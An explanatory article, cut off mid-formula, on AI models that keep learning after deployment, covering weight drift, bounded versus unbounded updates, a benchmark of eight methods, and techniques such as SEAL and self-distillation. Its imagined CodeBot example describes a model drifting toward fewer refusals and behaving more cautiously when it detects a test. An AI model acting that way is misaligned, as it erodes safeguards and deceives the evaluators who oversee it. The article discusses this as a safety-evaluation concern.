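# AI models that keep learning after deployment, and how far they can depart from the model that was tested

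## What does it mean for a deployed model to keep learning?

Continual learning is learning that continues after a developer releases an AI system, so that the system's experience in use causes lasting changes to it. Most AI models in use today do not learn this way. Their developers train them, stop the training, test the result and release it, so users get the same model six months later. Researchers and companies are now working on models that would keep changing. How far such a model could move from the one its developers tested depends on which part of it changes.

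### Weights, training runs and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple processing units, called neurons, arranged in layers and connected to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the activity of one neuron affects the next. The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until the network does something useful. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes learning as what happens when a model updates its weights. What the model knows, how it behaves and what it refuses to do all come from the same weights, and developers do not write them in line by line.

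A training run is one stretch of this process, from initial weights to final ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the training of a large model into two stages. Pre-training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and yields a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model for its intended use.

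This second stage includes fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs without correct answers to copy, and a scoring procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Training then adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The score may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check of whether a calculation is right or a program works. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification.

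Developers can save a model's weights to a file at any moment. The saved copy is called a checkpoint, and they can test it, release it, or restore it a year later.

### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a model as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After freezing, the model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so nothing a user types changes them, including feedback such as telling a chatbot that it did well. The developer may collect that feedback and use it to train a successor, which goes through its own tests before release.

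In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, replied that the model was a static file, which tens of thousands of identical servers load from one pristine copy. The programmer Simon Willison reposted the reply on his blog. In its current documentation page *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and to release any updated version under a new one.

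According to the same page, the software around the model can change while the weights stay the same. This software includes the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content, and the sampling logic that turns the model's probabilities into words. Anthropic acknowledges that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Frozen deployment therefore guarantees that users get the weights the evaluators had, but not that the tests were any good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. Still, any fault found in a frozen model's weights months after release was there from the start, and an evaluator can go back to the file and look for it.

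### What can persist from use

A deployed AI system can still learn in some ways when its model's weights are frozen, because people rarely use a bare model. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. Experience can make lasting changes to several parts of such a system.

The context window is the text a model can take in at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user supplies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 25 novels. A model can learn an unfamiliar convention from its context and apply it without any change to its weights, but it usually loses what it learned when the session ends.

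Stored text memories last longer. Software saves notes outside the model and copies the relevant ones back into the context window in later sessions. This is how a chatbot "remembers" a user's name. Transformer compares this method to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and relies on notes and tattoos. Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often keep a project's conventions and past lessons in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads before starting work.

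The program around the model, called the scaffold, can also change. It determines when the model runs, in what order the model plans and acts, and which tools (such as a web browser, database or code runner) it can use. A better routine or a new tool improves every later session, and an agent can write some of these improvements itself.

Finally, a deployed model can learn through changes to its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes this from text memory by how harm can be corrected. Someone can delete a stored document that causes harm, but removing a harmful pattern from the weights requires altering the model's parameters precisely, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

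A developer who has kept the checkpoint that was tested and released can undo weight changes by restoring it, but this discards everything the model has learned since, good and bad. There is no dependable way to remove one lesson from the weights and leave the rest, as there is with text memory. Text notes also leave the tested network unchanged, however odd the notes become, whereas a weight update changes the network that interprets them. The update alters the same weights that hold the model's earlier abilities and its training to refuse dangerous requests. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, no firewall separates the two.

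Text memory can still cause harm, because a bad note can make a model behave badly even when its weights are frozen. But a person can find and read the note.

### A definition and three distinctions

Researchers disagree about which of these traces count as learning. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field today largely treats continual learning in language models as a problem of context management, which means giving an unchanged model the right text.

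*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of six posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, gives the broadest careful definition. Its introductory post counts an agent built on a large language model (LLM) as a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, whether to its weights, context, memory banks, scaffold or tools. Whether an agent meets this definition is close to a yes-or-no matter, but how well it learns is a matter of degree. The post assesses this by whether the updates are constant, whether they efficiently add useful knowledge and skills, and whether the agent keeps the abilities it already had. Losing those abilities while learning new material is called catastrophic forgetting.

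By this definition, an agent with a CLAUDE.md file is a continual learner, though a weak one. Such a broad definition is sensible for a survey of the whole subject. But changes to the weights are the hard case for the narrower question of how far a model can depart from its tested version, so "continual learning" below means changes to the weights unless otherwise stated.

The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, adds three distinctions between kinds of learner. The first is between bounded and unbounded updates. Updates are unbounded if they can move the agent arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that was extensively tested before release. More precisely, let θ₀ be the weights of that checkpoint, θₙ the weights after n updates, and d(θ₀, θₙ) the drift, some measure of the difference between them. The updates are bounded if there is a fixed limit D such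 that d(θ₀, θₙ) ≤ D for every n.

Keeping each update small does not bound the total change, because a thousand equal steps in one direction end a thousand times as far from the start as one step. The limit's usefulness also depends on whether d measures the difference between two lists of numbers or between two patterns of behaviour. Evaluators care mainly about behaviour, so a limit loose enough to admit a model with quite different refusals would not reassure them, even though the model would satisfy the formula.

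Updates can also be legible or inscrutable. A legible update, such as a line added to a text file, is one that a person can read and understand. A change spread over millions of weights is usually inscrutable, although interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside networks) might make some weight changes readable. Agents will probably use both kinds of update. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the fourth post, predicts that some memories will be more efficient to store as text and others to distil into weights.

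The last distinction is between individual and shared memories. Several Claude Code agents working on one task from the same CLAUDE.md file are an early example of sharing. When memories are stored in weights, a developer might update one model on everyone's sessions, or might give each customer a separate adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights on top of a frozen base model. Sharing spreads lessons to everyone at once, whether they are useful or mistaken. Separate adapters confine a mistake to one customer, but the developer then has thousands of slightly different models to test instead of one.

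*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes all three as spectrums, with much more severe risks toward the unbounded and inscrutable ends. This is because, when an agent's learning is stored as text, overseers can check the file for a worrying change of goals and delete the memories if the agent has moved too far from its tested behaviour. They can't do either in the same way when the learning is opaque.

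### How often the model changes

Weight updates also differ in how often they happen. At the slow end, developers release a new version every few months. Anthropic's documentation lists Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 as separate fixed models, and ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026), a news round-up from November, reports two further releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. User feedback may well have shaped these models, but it did so before release, and each version can be tested in its final form.

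Models further along the scale get a new checkpoint every few hours. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has updated its own model from users' sessions as often as every five hours. At that pace, six months of updates would produce roughly 870 successive sets of weights. Each set is still a file that somebody could test, but they would have to finish within five hours to do so before the next update.

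At the fast end, the weights change after every exchange, or even during one. Google's Titans design is a partial example, in which a small memory module beside the main model updates its own weights in real time when it receives surprising input, while the core stays frozen. Freezing the core limits how much of the network can change, but does not by itself limit how much the whole system's behavior can change.

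How often a model changes doesn't determine how far it drifts. A model that changes every minute may stay close to its starting point, while a single large fine-tuning run may move a model a long way in an afternoon. Frequency does determine how much time anyone has to examine one version before the next replaces it. A company can also have models that update at different frequencies. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it plausible that developers will use constantly updating agents mostly inside the company and release periodic snapshots to the public, at whatever pace thorough testing allows.

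### One coding assistant over six months

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the difference with an imagined coding assistant called CodeBot. Its developer trains it on code written up to January, and evaluators then test it. CodeBot refuses to write malware and explains why, gives limited help with known software vulnerabilities, with warnings, and by default writes code that follows standard security guidelines. It passes, and the developer releases it.

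Suppose first that CodeBot is frozen, so its weights don't change after release. If a new software library comes out in March, the weights still contain nothing about it in June. A team can correct the same mistake a hundred times and see it again the next morning. The evaluators' findings about the weights also remain as accurate as they were at release.

Suppose the same CodeBot starts from the same point but updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. It learns the March library and the team's conventions, as intended. Some users are security researchers with good reasons to discuss vulnerabilities, and CodeBot gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities, although nobody set out to teach it that. Other users, most of them legitimate professionals or merely annoyed, push back when it refuses a request and are happier when it gives in. Over thousands of exchanges,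 the updates make CodeBot less likely to refuse. It might even learn to act more cautiously whenever a conversation resembles a test, in which case new tests would make it look safer than it is.

This is a thought experiment with no measurements. The same procedure could also make CodeBot more careful than it was in January if users complained loudly about insecure code. In either case, the name "CodeBot" no longer refers to one set of weights. The Initiative writes that "users consume a process," meaning that the model they use keeps changing after the evaluators have tested it.

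Developers decide when to stop a training run and which checkpoint to keep, so evaluators have one definite model to examine. An open-ended stream of updates has no final checkpoint. Each update starts from the model that earlier updates produced, and what the model learns next depends partly on how it has already changed, because a changed model gives different answers and so receives different reactions. The updates may only lead slowly to a model that a single, well-chosen training run could have produced directly, or the range of models that could result may keep widening for as long as the updates continue.

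## Why do developers want models that keep learning?

Developers usually want a model to keep learning because a frozen model, though easier to test, can't get better at a job by doing it.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made the best-known version of this case in a June 2025 essay. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his show. They tidied automatic transcripts, picked clips to post and co-wrote essays with him passage by passage. These are short tasks with text as input and output, the kind language models should do best, but he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors also had a lot to learn at first, but they became very good because they noticed small things, thought about what the audience liked and changed how they worked.

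Patel compares the present way of teaching a model to a saxophone lesson in which a student is sent away after the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and a new student has to play from the notes. Better notes would not help much. Patel did see something like real learning within a single session, where the model's suggestions became good after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but the improvement was gone by the next session. Summaries preserved only part of what the model had learned. Claude Code would often undo an optimisation he had worked out with it because the summary left out the reason for the change.

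This is one user's experience with the models of mid-2025, and Patel says he is not an AI researcher. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had argued on Patel's podcast that white-collar jobs would be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled, because companies can easily collect data on each task. Based on that experience, Patel thinks less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. He expects models would do many subtasks passably but still not be usable as employees.

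Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel in November 2025 that continual learning is important. He argued that the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) suggests a system that can already do everything when it arrives. By that standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", because people have a foundation of skills and learn the rest as they go. He imagines releasing something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, eager and fairly ignorant, which then learns to be a programmer or a doctor. Under this plan, evaluators would test the model before it had learned the job it would go on to do.

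Both men also see an advantage over human workers, because copies of one model could learn thousands of jobs at once and pool what they learned. Patel thinks such a model might become superintelligent in practice without further improvements to its algorithms. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied beneath the June essay that this depends on how much computation the learning takes. He puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3×10²³ operations and expects training runs of 10²⁷ soon, which is over 3,000 times as much. If machines could learn as efficiently as people with the same amount of computation, existing hardware would be enough for vastly superhuman systems almost immediately. Greenblatt expects companies to automate AI research before their models match the best human learners.

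### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want AI to discover things that nobody knows yet, whereas Patel's complaint is about knowledge that people already have and can't easily pass on. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human-written data that could improve a strong model, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems and technologies. An agent would have to find those by acting and seeing what happens. Their main example is AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

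Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from a "stream" of experience lasting months or years, instead of short conversations with nothing carried over between them. A health agent, for example, would follow a user's sleep and activity over many months and adjust its advice. At present a human rater typically judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the model can't discover a strategy that the rater underrates. Silver and Sutton would instead reward the agent for measured results, such as resting heart rate or exam marks. The user's satisfaction would adjust which measurements count, so the goal of the learning could change as the model does.

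AlphaProof shows that learning from experience can go well past the human examples. It is weaker evidence for the health agent, because changes in a person's health don't provide the exact, immediate feedback that a proof checker does. Silver and Sutton note that an agent may adapt by any means, including by using feedback in its context, so its weights don't have to change.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) give a more general reason for wanting learning after release in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. Developers train a model on a fixed collection of data, then release it into a world that differs from that data. The researchers argue that a larger collection doesn't solve this, because real life always includes rare cases missing from the data and keeps changing. When a model fits its surroundings badly, human experts have to gather new data and rebuild it, so learning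 is "outsourced" to the engineers.

Their remedy combines two kinds of learning that researchers usually study separately. System A learns from observation, by predicting parts of its input from other parts, as language models do in pre-training. It works well with huge amounts of data, but it can't choose what to look at next and is poor at distinguishing causes from correlations. System B learns from action. It searches for a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where r is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over what might happen. System B can find new solutions, but it needs a great many attempts and a well-specified reward. Each system can help the other. For example, System A can provide a compact picture of the world that leaves System B far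 fewer possibilities to search.

A third part, System M, decides which kind of learning to use and on what data. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* (2026) describes it as a controller that monitors prediction errors, uncertainty and task performance. System M would stay fixed during one agent's lifetime while Systems A and B changed. Developers would improve System M over millions of simulated lifetimes by favouring agents that learn quickly and robustly.

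This is a roadmap, and nobody has built the system. Keeping System M fixed would not keep the agent near its starting point, because the same learning rule can produce very different results depending on what the agent encounters. Learning can also remove abilities. In an example from Dupoux and colleagues, babies can tell individual monkey faces apart at six months but lose this ability by nine months, as they specialise in human faces.

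### Whether notes and retraining would do

Several people close to the field doubt that continual learning is necessary. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, calls it an irresistible puzzle for researchers and expects that scaling up current systems will be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who replied to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks that models would still transform the economy without continual learning, even if they stayed at roughly their current level.

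Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems." That claim leaves open whether models need the ability. In February 2026 he told Patel that trained models are already very good at learning within a context of a million tokens, and that the only obstacle to longer contexts is the cost of running them. If he is right, a model could take in months of a user's work as text, and its weights would never need to change.

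Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks reinforcement learning could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he regards both as differences of degree, and both are shrinking. For Patel's podcast tasks, he suspects that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough, and that companies just haven't made it an easy-to-use feature. In many other jobs, he thinks the main obstacle is something other than learning on the job, because at the time models were failing at software tasks that take a person three hours, which is too short for such learning to matter much.

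Long contexts and retraining often appear together as the cheap alternative to "real" continual learning, but only retraining makes the weights drift.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel responded to the laboratories' great effort to train skills into models one at a time, on tasks with checkable outcomes. He wrote that this whole approach would be doomed if a humanlike learner were close. The effort suggests that the laboratories weren't counting on such a learner soon, but it may equally mean that training on checkable tasks was the best investment available that year.

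### Eight methods on the same tests

Most of this argument relies on analogy. Harrington and colleagues tested part of it in July 2026 by giving eight methods the same sequences of tasks. Except in one experiment with web tasks, every method started from Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

| Method | What it changes | What it carries to the next stage |
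|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The prompt | An evolved set of instructions |
| ACE | The prompt | A playbook of short written lessons |
| SFT (supervised fine-tuning) | All the weights | The trained weights |
| SDFT (fine-tuning with self-distillation) | All the weights | The trained weights, which also act as an anchor |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | All the weights | The trained weights |
| SDPO (learning from its own better and worse answers) | All the weights | The trained weights and a pool of ranked answers |
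| Cartridges | A small add-on to a frozen network | A new add-on for each stage, built from all the material so far |
| In-place TTT | Some weights, while it reads an input | Nothing from the input, since the changes are reset |

After each stage, Harrington and colleagues tested the model on the tasks from every stage, past and future. R(i, j) is the score on task j after training stage i, where stage 0 is the untrained model and K is the last stage. Backward transfer is the average of R(K, k) − R(k, k), so a negative value means later learning damaged earlier skills. Forward transfer is the average of R(k−1, k) − R(0, k), which measures whether earlier stages prepared the model for tasks it had not yet trained on.

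The first sequence had 500 training examples for each of three unrelated skills: using software tools, answering questions about financial reports, and answering questions about biology. GEPA improved by almost 40% on the financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE showed a milder version of the same pattern. Only SDFT finished at or above the untrained model's score on all three skills. SDPO finished above it on finance and biology, and both methods kept tool-use scores at around 55–60%. The two compression methods, Cartridges and In-place TTT, stayed flat or got worse. Some of this forgetting may be superficial, because each task required its own answer format and a right answer in the wrong format scored zero.

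The second sequence tested whether a model could learn facts that had changed while retaining facts that had not. Harrington and colleagues used four snapshots of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and scored answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct ones. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.18 in the first period and 0.24 in the third, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT did worse, and its score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts, with a best gain of 6.2 points, and retained the stable facts.

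Most of the damage SDFT did here comes from bad data. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat a page or reorder a list. When Harrington and colleagues filtered those out and gave partial credit for near misses, scores on stable facts stayed level under both SDFT and SDPO. SFT and SDFT learned nothing new and harmed nothing. GRPO and SDPO each reached about 0.22 on changed facts in the last period, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. That is a small but real advantage for two ways of changing the weights. However, none of the eight methods looks anything up, whereas a company that wanted a chatbot to know this month's facts would normally let it search.

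In the third sequence, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The untrained model was right about half the time. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse at predicting later years, SFT stayed near chance, and Cartridges held at 55–58%. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, which Harrington and colleagues count as a success for a method that retains its earlier state. But the data stop at 2020, so the last of those future-year scores can only be based on that year's 50 test filings. A score of 62% would mean 31 correct answers out of 50, and random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

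The last experiment is the closest to real use. An agent worked through chains of linked steps in a web app, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it to a message. With an ACE playbook, a 32-billion-parameter model succeeded on 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. Fine-tuning took an 8-billion-parameter model from zero to 40.0% on three-step chains, and to 60.0% on single steps, where it beat the larger model with or without the playbook. The comparison doesn't show whether keeping notes or updating weights works better, because the models differ in size and the smaller one learned from hundreds of successful runs by a stronger teacher, whereas the playbook came from 25 to 30 of the agent's own chains.

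Harrington and colleagues also conclude from these chains that models fail to use a long history even when it fits in the context window. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which has a million-token window, fell from 47% on single steps to 7% on three-step chains in the email app. DeepSeek V3.2, with a window an eighth of that size, fell from 70% to 30%. But if each step fails independently, a 47% chance of success per step gives about 10% over three steps, and a 70% chance gives 34%, so accumulated errors would account for most of the drop.

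Changing the weights beat changing the prompt most clearly when the model had to accumulate unrelated skills. It was also modestly better at updating facts without causing unintended changes elsewhere. Changing the prompt adapted the model faster, and written lessons clearly helped in the web tasks. A larger model might make better use of its notes, and Harrington and colleagues warn that their ranking may not hold for larger models or models that reason step by step.

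They also chose each learning rate (the size of the steps in training) to keep the total movement of the weights below the point at which models had collapsed. At ten times the chosen rate, plain fine-tuning ruined the model in roughly one stage of 500 examples. The methods that accumulated skills did so within this limit and over three to six stages, while a deployed model might go through hundreds.

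### The forecasts, and what depends on them

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, as Transformer reports. On the public evidence, that has not happened. No method did well in all four settings of the July comparison, and Anthropic still promises in its documentation that the weights behind a model ID will not change. But Douglas didn't say what would count as satisfying, and a company could have better methods in private than academics can test on a small open model. Someone content with frequent retraining might even consider Cursor's updates every five hours a satisfying solution.

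The longer-term forecasts have not yet come due. Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, so that an AI video editor would understand his channel after six months as well as a human editor would. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied with a 50% chance by the end of 2028, arguing that AI systems will by then be speeding up the research. In that scenario, developers make progress without a single breakthrough by adding a fine-tuning run every week and later every day, using more and more data from real work, until a more elegant method replaces this makeshift one. Patel also expects a broken early version first, because companies have every incentive to release what they have.

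If giving a model text turns out to be enough, developers may rarely let its weights change without limit. A company whose customers are happy with a long context and a good file of notes has little reason to change a model that has already passed its tests, and serving one frozen network to everybody is cheaper than keeping a different one for each customer. Amodei has suggested that leaving out continual learning might be one way to make AI systems safe. In early 2026 he doubted that it was needed at all, though he added that nobody knows yet.

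Weekly retraining is harder to classify, because its changes add up only if each run starts from last week's model instead of the tested checkpoint. Demand for changing the weights will probably be strongest for skills that the people who have them can't fully put into words, such as an editor's feel for an audience, because notes work worst for those.

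## How can experience change a model's weights?

Almost every method for storing experience in a model's weights repeats one small calculation, the gradient update. The methods differ in what they feed into it and what they do with the new weights.

### One gradient update

A gradient update starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output was. The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving each weight a small step the other way lowers the loss. If θₙ stands for the weights after n updates, the rule is

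θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η ∇L(θₙ)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate, or step size.

Suppose a tiny model estimates how many hours a programming job will take. It multiplies the number of files by w₁ = 0.5 and the number of bugs by w₂ = 0.25, then adds the results. For a job with one file and two bugs, it predicts 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1 hour, but the job takes two. With the squared error as the loss, L = (1 − 2)² = 1. The gradient for each weight is 2 × (prediction − actual hours) × input, which gives −2 for w₁ and −4 for w₂. With a learning rate of η = 0.05, the update raises w₁ to 0.6 and w₂ to 0.45. The model now predicts 1.5 hours for the same job, and the loss falls to 0.25. Each further update on this job halves the remaining error, so the weights approach 0.7 and 0.65.

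The original model also predicted one hour for a job with two files and no bugs. If that was right, the retrained model is wrong, because it now predicts 1.4 hours. This is catastrophic forgetting on a small scale. Both jobs depend on w₁, so learning about one changed the prediction for the other. Freezing w₁ would avoid this, because only w₂ would change, rising to 0.75, and the model would get both jobs right. But each bug would then add 45 minutes to future estimates instead of 15.

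The weights settled in this example only because the target stayed at two hours. If jobs kept getting longer, or if the target depended on the model's own earlier answers, the updates could keep changing the weights indefinitely.

The same rule works for a language model with billions of weights. The model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Raising that probability from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 1.39 to 0.69. Any text can therefore provide an error signal without anyone labeling it. How far the model can get from its starting point depends on who chooses the data, what provides the error signal, which weights can change, and whether anyone saves the changed weights.

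### A model that writes its own training material

Fine-tuning a model directly on a document teaches it little. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tested this on passages from SQuAD, a collection of short texts with questions about them. Without the passage in front of it, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning and 33.5% after. In their method, SEAL, the model rewrites the passage before training on it, as a student might turn a textbook chapter into notes.

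SEAL runs one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the model receives a passage and lists statements that follow from it. This list is a "self-edit". An ordinary fine-tuning run on the list turns the weights θ into θ′, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of self-edit that led to good answers. The loss of the outer loop is

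L(θ) = −E[r(SE, τ, θ)]

where r is the reward for self-edit SE on the questions τ, and E is the average over passages and self-edits.

Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms were unstable here, so Zweiger and colleagues used a simpler procedure. The model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and for each passage the researchers kept the one that produced the best updated model. They then fine-tuned the original model to write self-edits like the ones they had kept. They tried each self-edit three times, so one round required training and testing 750 temporary models, which took about six hours on two high-end chips.

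After two rounds of the outer loop, training on a self-edit raised accuracy to 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for self-edits the model wrote before those rounds and 46.3% for notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When the model learned 200 passages together, SEAL scored 43.8% and GPT-4.1's notes 39.4%. But accuracy was above 49% without any reinforcement learning when the researchers instead asked the model for a long list of implications, or asked it to rewrite the passage in several ways. Across the five wordings they tried, two rounds of the outer loop added between 2.5 and 11.4 points.

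In a second experiment, the model chose how to train instead of writing the training text. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, was given visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, each with a few solved examples. Its self-edit set the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and whether to add variations such as rotated copies of the examples. After reinforcement learning, 29 of 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer, up from 20% before. The 40 attempts covered only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a good configuration could solve them. A hand-tuned configuration solved all eight.

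SEAL gives the model some influence over its own weights, but people still choose the passages and supply the questions that determine the reward. The inner loop puts its changes into LoRA, a common type of adapter, and the outer loop discards the temporary model θ′ after scoring it. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any computer program, but SEAL allows only training data and settings for a fixed update procedure. Zweiger and colleagues suggest letting the model write its own test questions too, so that it could learn from text that has no questions supplied. If the model misread the passage, the same error could then appear in both its training data and its test, and the model could be rewarded for it.

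In another SEAL experiment, one model was updated on eight passages in a row, and each change was kept. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, although the model did not collapse. SEAL has no mechanism to prevent this forgetting.

### A model that teaches itself from a correction

SEAL gives each self-edit a single rating, better or worse. Self-distillation gives the model an error signal for every token it writes and doesn't need test questions.

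Distillation usually means training a small "student" model to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) uses one model in both roles. The teacher's prompt contains a question and an expert's demonstration of how to answer it, which could be a correction, while the student's prompt contains only the question. Language models can follow an example in their context, so the teacher gives better answers, and training moves that improvement into the student's weights.

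Their method is SDFT, one of the eight that Harrington and colleagues compared. First, the student writes its own answer y to question x. The teacher, which also has the demonstration c, goes through the same answer and gives its own probabilities for each next token. An update then shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss is the KL divergence between them:

L(θ) = E[log π_θ(y|x) − log π(y|x,c)]

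Here π_θ(y|x) is the student's probability of writing y, π(y|x,c) is the teacher's, and the average is over answers that the student writes. Suppose the student is equally likely to call either of two software tools, while the teacher's probabilities are 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results by measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from teacher to student.

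Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to copy the expert's answer, which may be unlike anything the model would have written. The teacher's answer is closer to the model's own style. On a set of tool-use tasks, the teacher's outputs diverged from the base model's by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The teacher solved all of these tasks, up from 42% without demonstrations. This improvement is less impressive because each demonstration contains the correct call.

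Training on chemistry questions raised the model's score on them from 32.1% to 70.2% with SDFT and to 66.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. Its average score on six general tests fell from 65.5 to 64.5 with SDFT and to 53.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. Training on tool use and on medicine gave the same pattern. SDFT also taught the model facts about natural disasters that happened after its original training, and 89% of its answers were correct in every detail. That figure was 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and 9% after training on the articles alone.

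The general averages don't show some of the changes in individual test scores. After the chemistry training, the SDFT model's score for following instructions precisely fell from 74.3 to 66.8, while its programming score rose. None of the six tests measures whether a model still refuses dangerous requests.

SDFT changes every weight and keeps the changes, so how far the model drifts depends largely on the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues compared three versions of the teacher. Freezing the teacher at the base weights made training stable, but the student learned less because the teacher didn't incorporate what the student had already learned. When the current student was its own teacher, small random changes fed back on themselves and training broke down. The researchers chose a running average, in which the teacher's weights move between 1% and 5% of the way towards the student's after each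 update.

Such a teacher follows the student with a delay. If each update moves the teacher's weights 2% of the way toward the student's, the original weights make up less than half of the teacher after 35 updates and about 0.2% after 300. The averaging steadies learning, but it soon stops anchoring the student to the tested model. *iSDFT* (2026), a follow-up, calls SDFT a "maximum-plasticity choice" because each update aims to match the teacher's probabilities fully instead of moving part of the way toward them.

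SDFT takes about two and a half times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning, and it only works if the model is good at learning from its context. On the chemistry questions, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion parameters, but seven points higher when the model had 14 billion. It also worked poorly for larger changes, such as getting a model that answers directly to reason step by step. Sometimes the student picked up unintended habits that made sense only for the teacher, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. The researchers used expert demonstrations throughout and left learning from user conversations to future work.

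### Learning while reading

In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights using the input it is working on. SEAL's puzzle experiment is one example. Another version uses the text itself as training data while the model reads it.

When a standard language model reads a long document, its attention layers look back at every earlier token, so processing each new token gets slower as the document grows. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) let the model look back only about 8,000 tokens and store the rest in its weights. The model predicts each token and compares its prediction with the token that follows. About every 1,000 tokens, it makes one gradient update, by the same rule as in the two-weight example, and continues with the new weights. It therefore makes about 128 updates while reading a text of 128,000 tokens.

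A transformer, the usual design for a language model, is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Tandon and colleagues freeze most of the network and update only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the blocks. To protect what the model learned in pre-training, they give each of those blocks a second feed-forward layer that never changes.

"End-to-end" refers to how the developer prepares the starting weights W₀. Standard training looks for weights that predict well as they are. Here the training loss is

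L(W₀) = (1/T) Σ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

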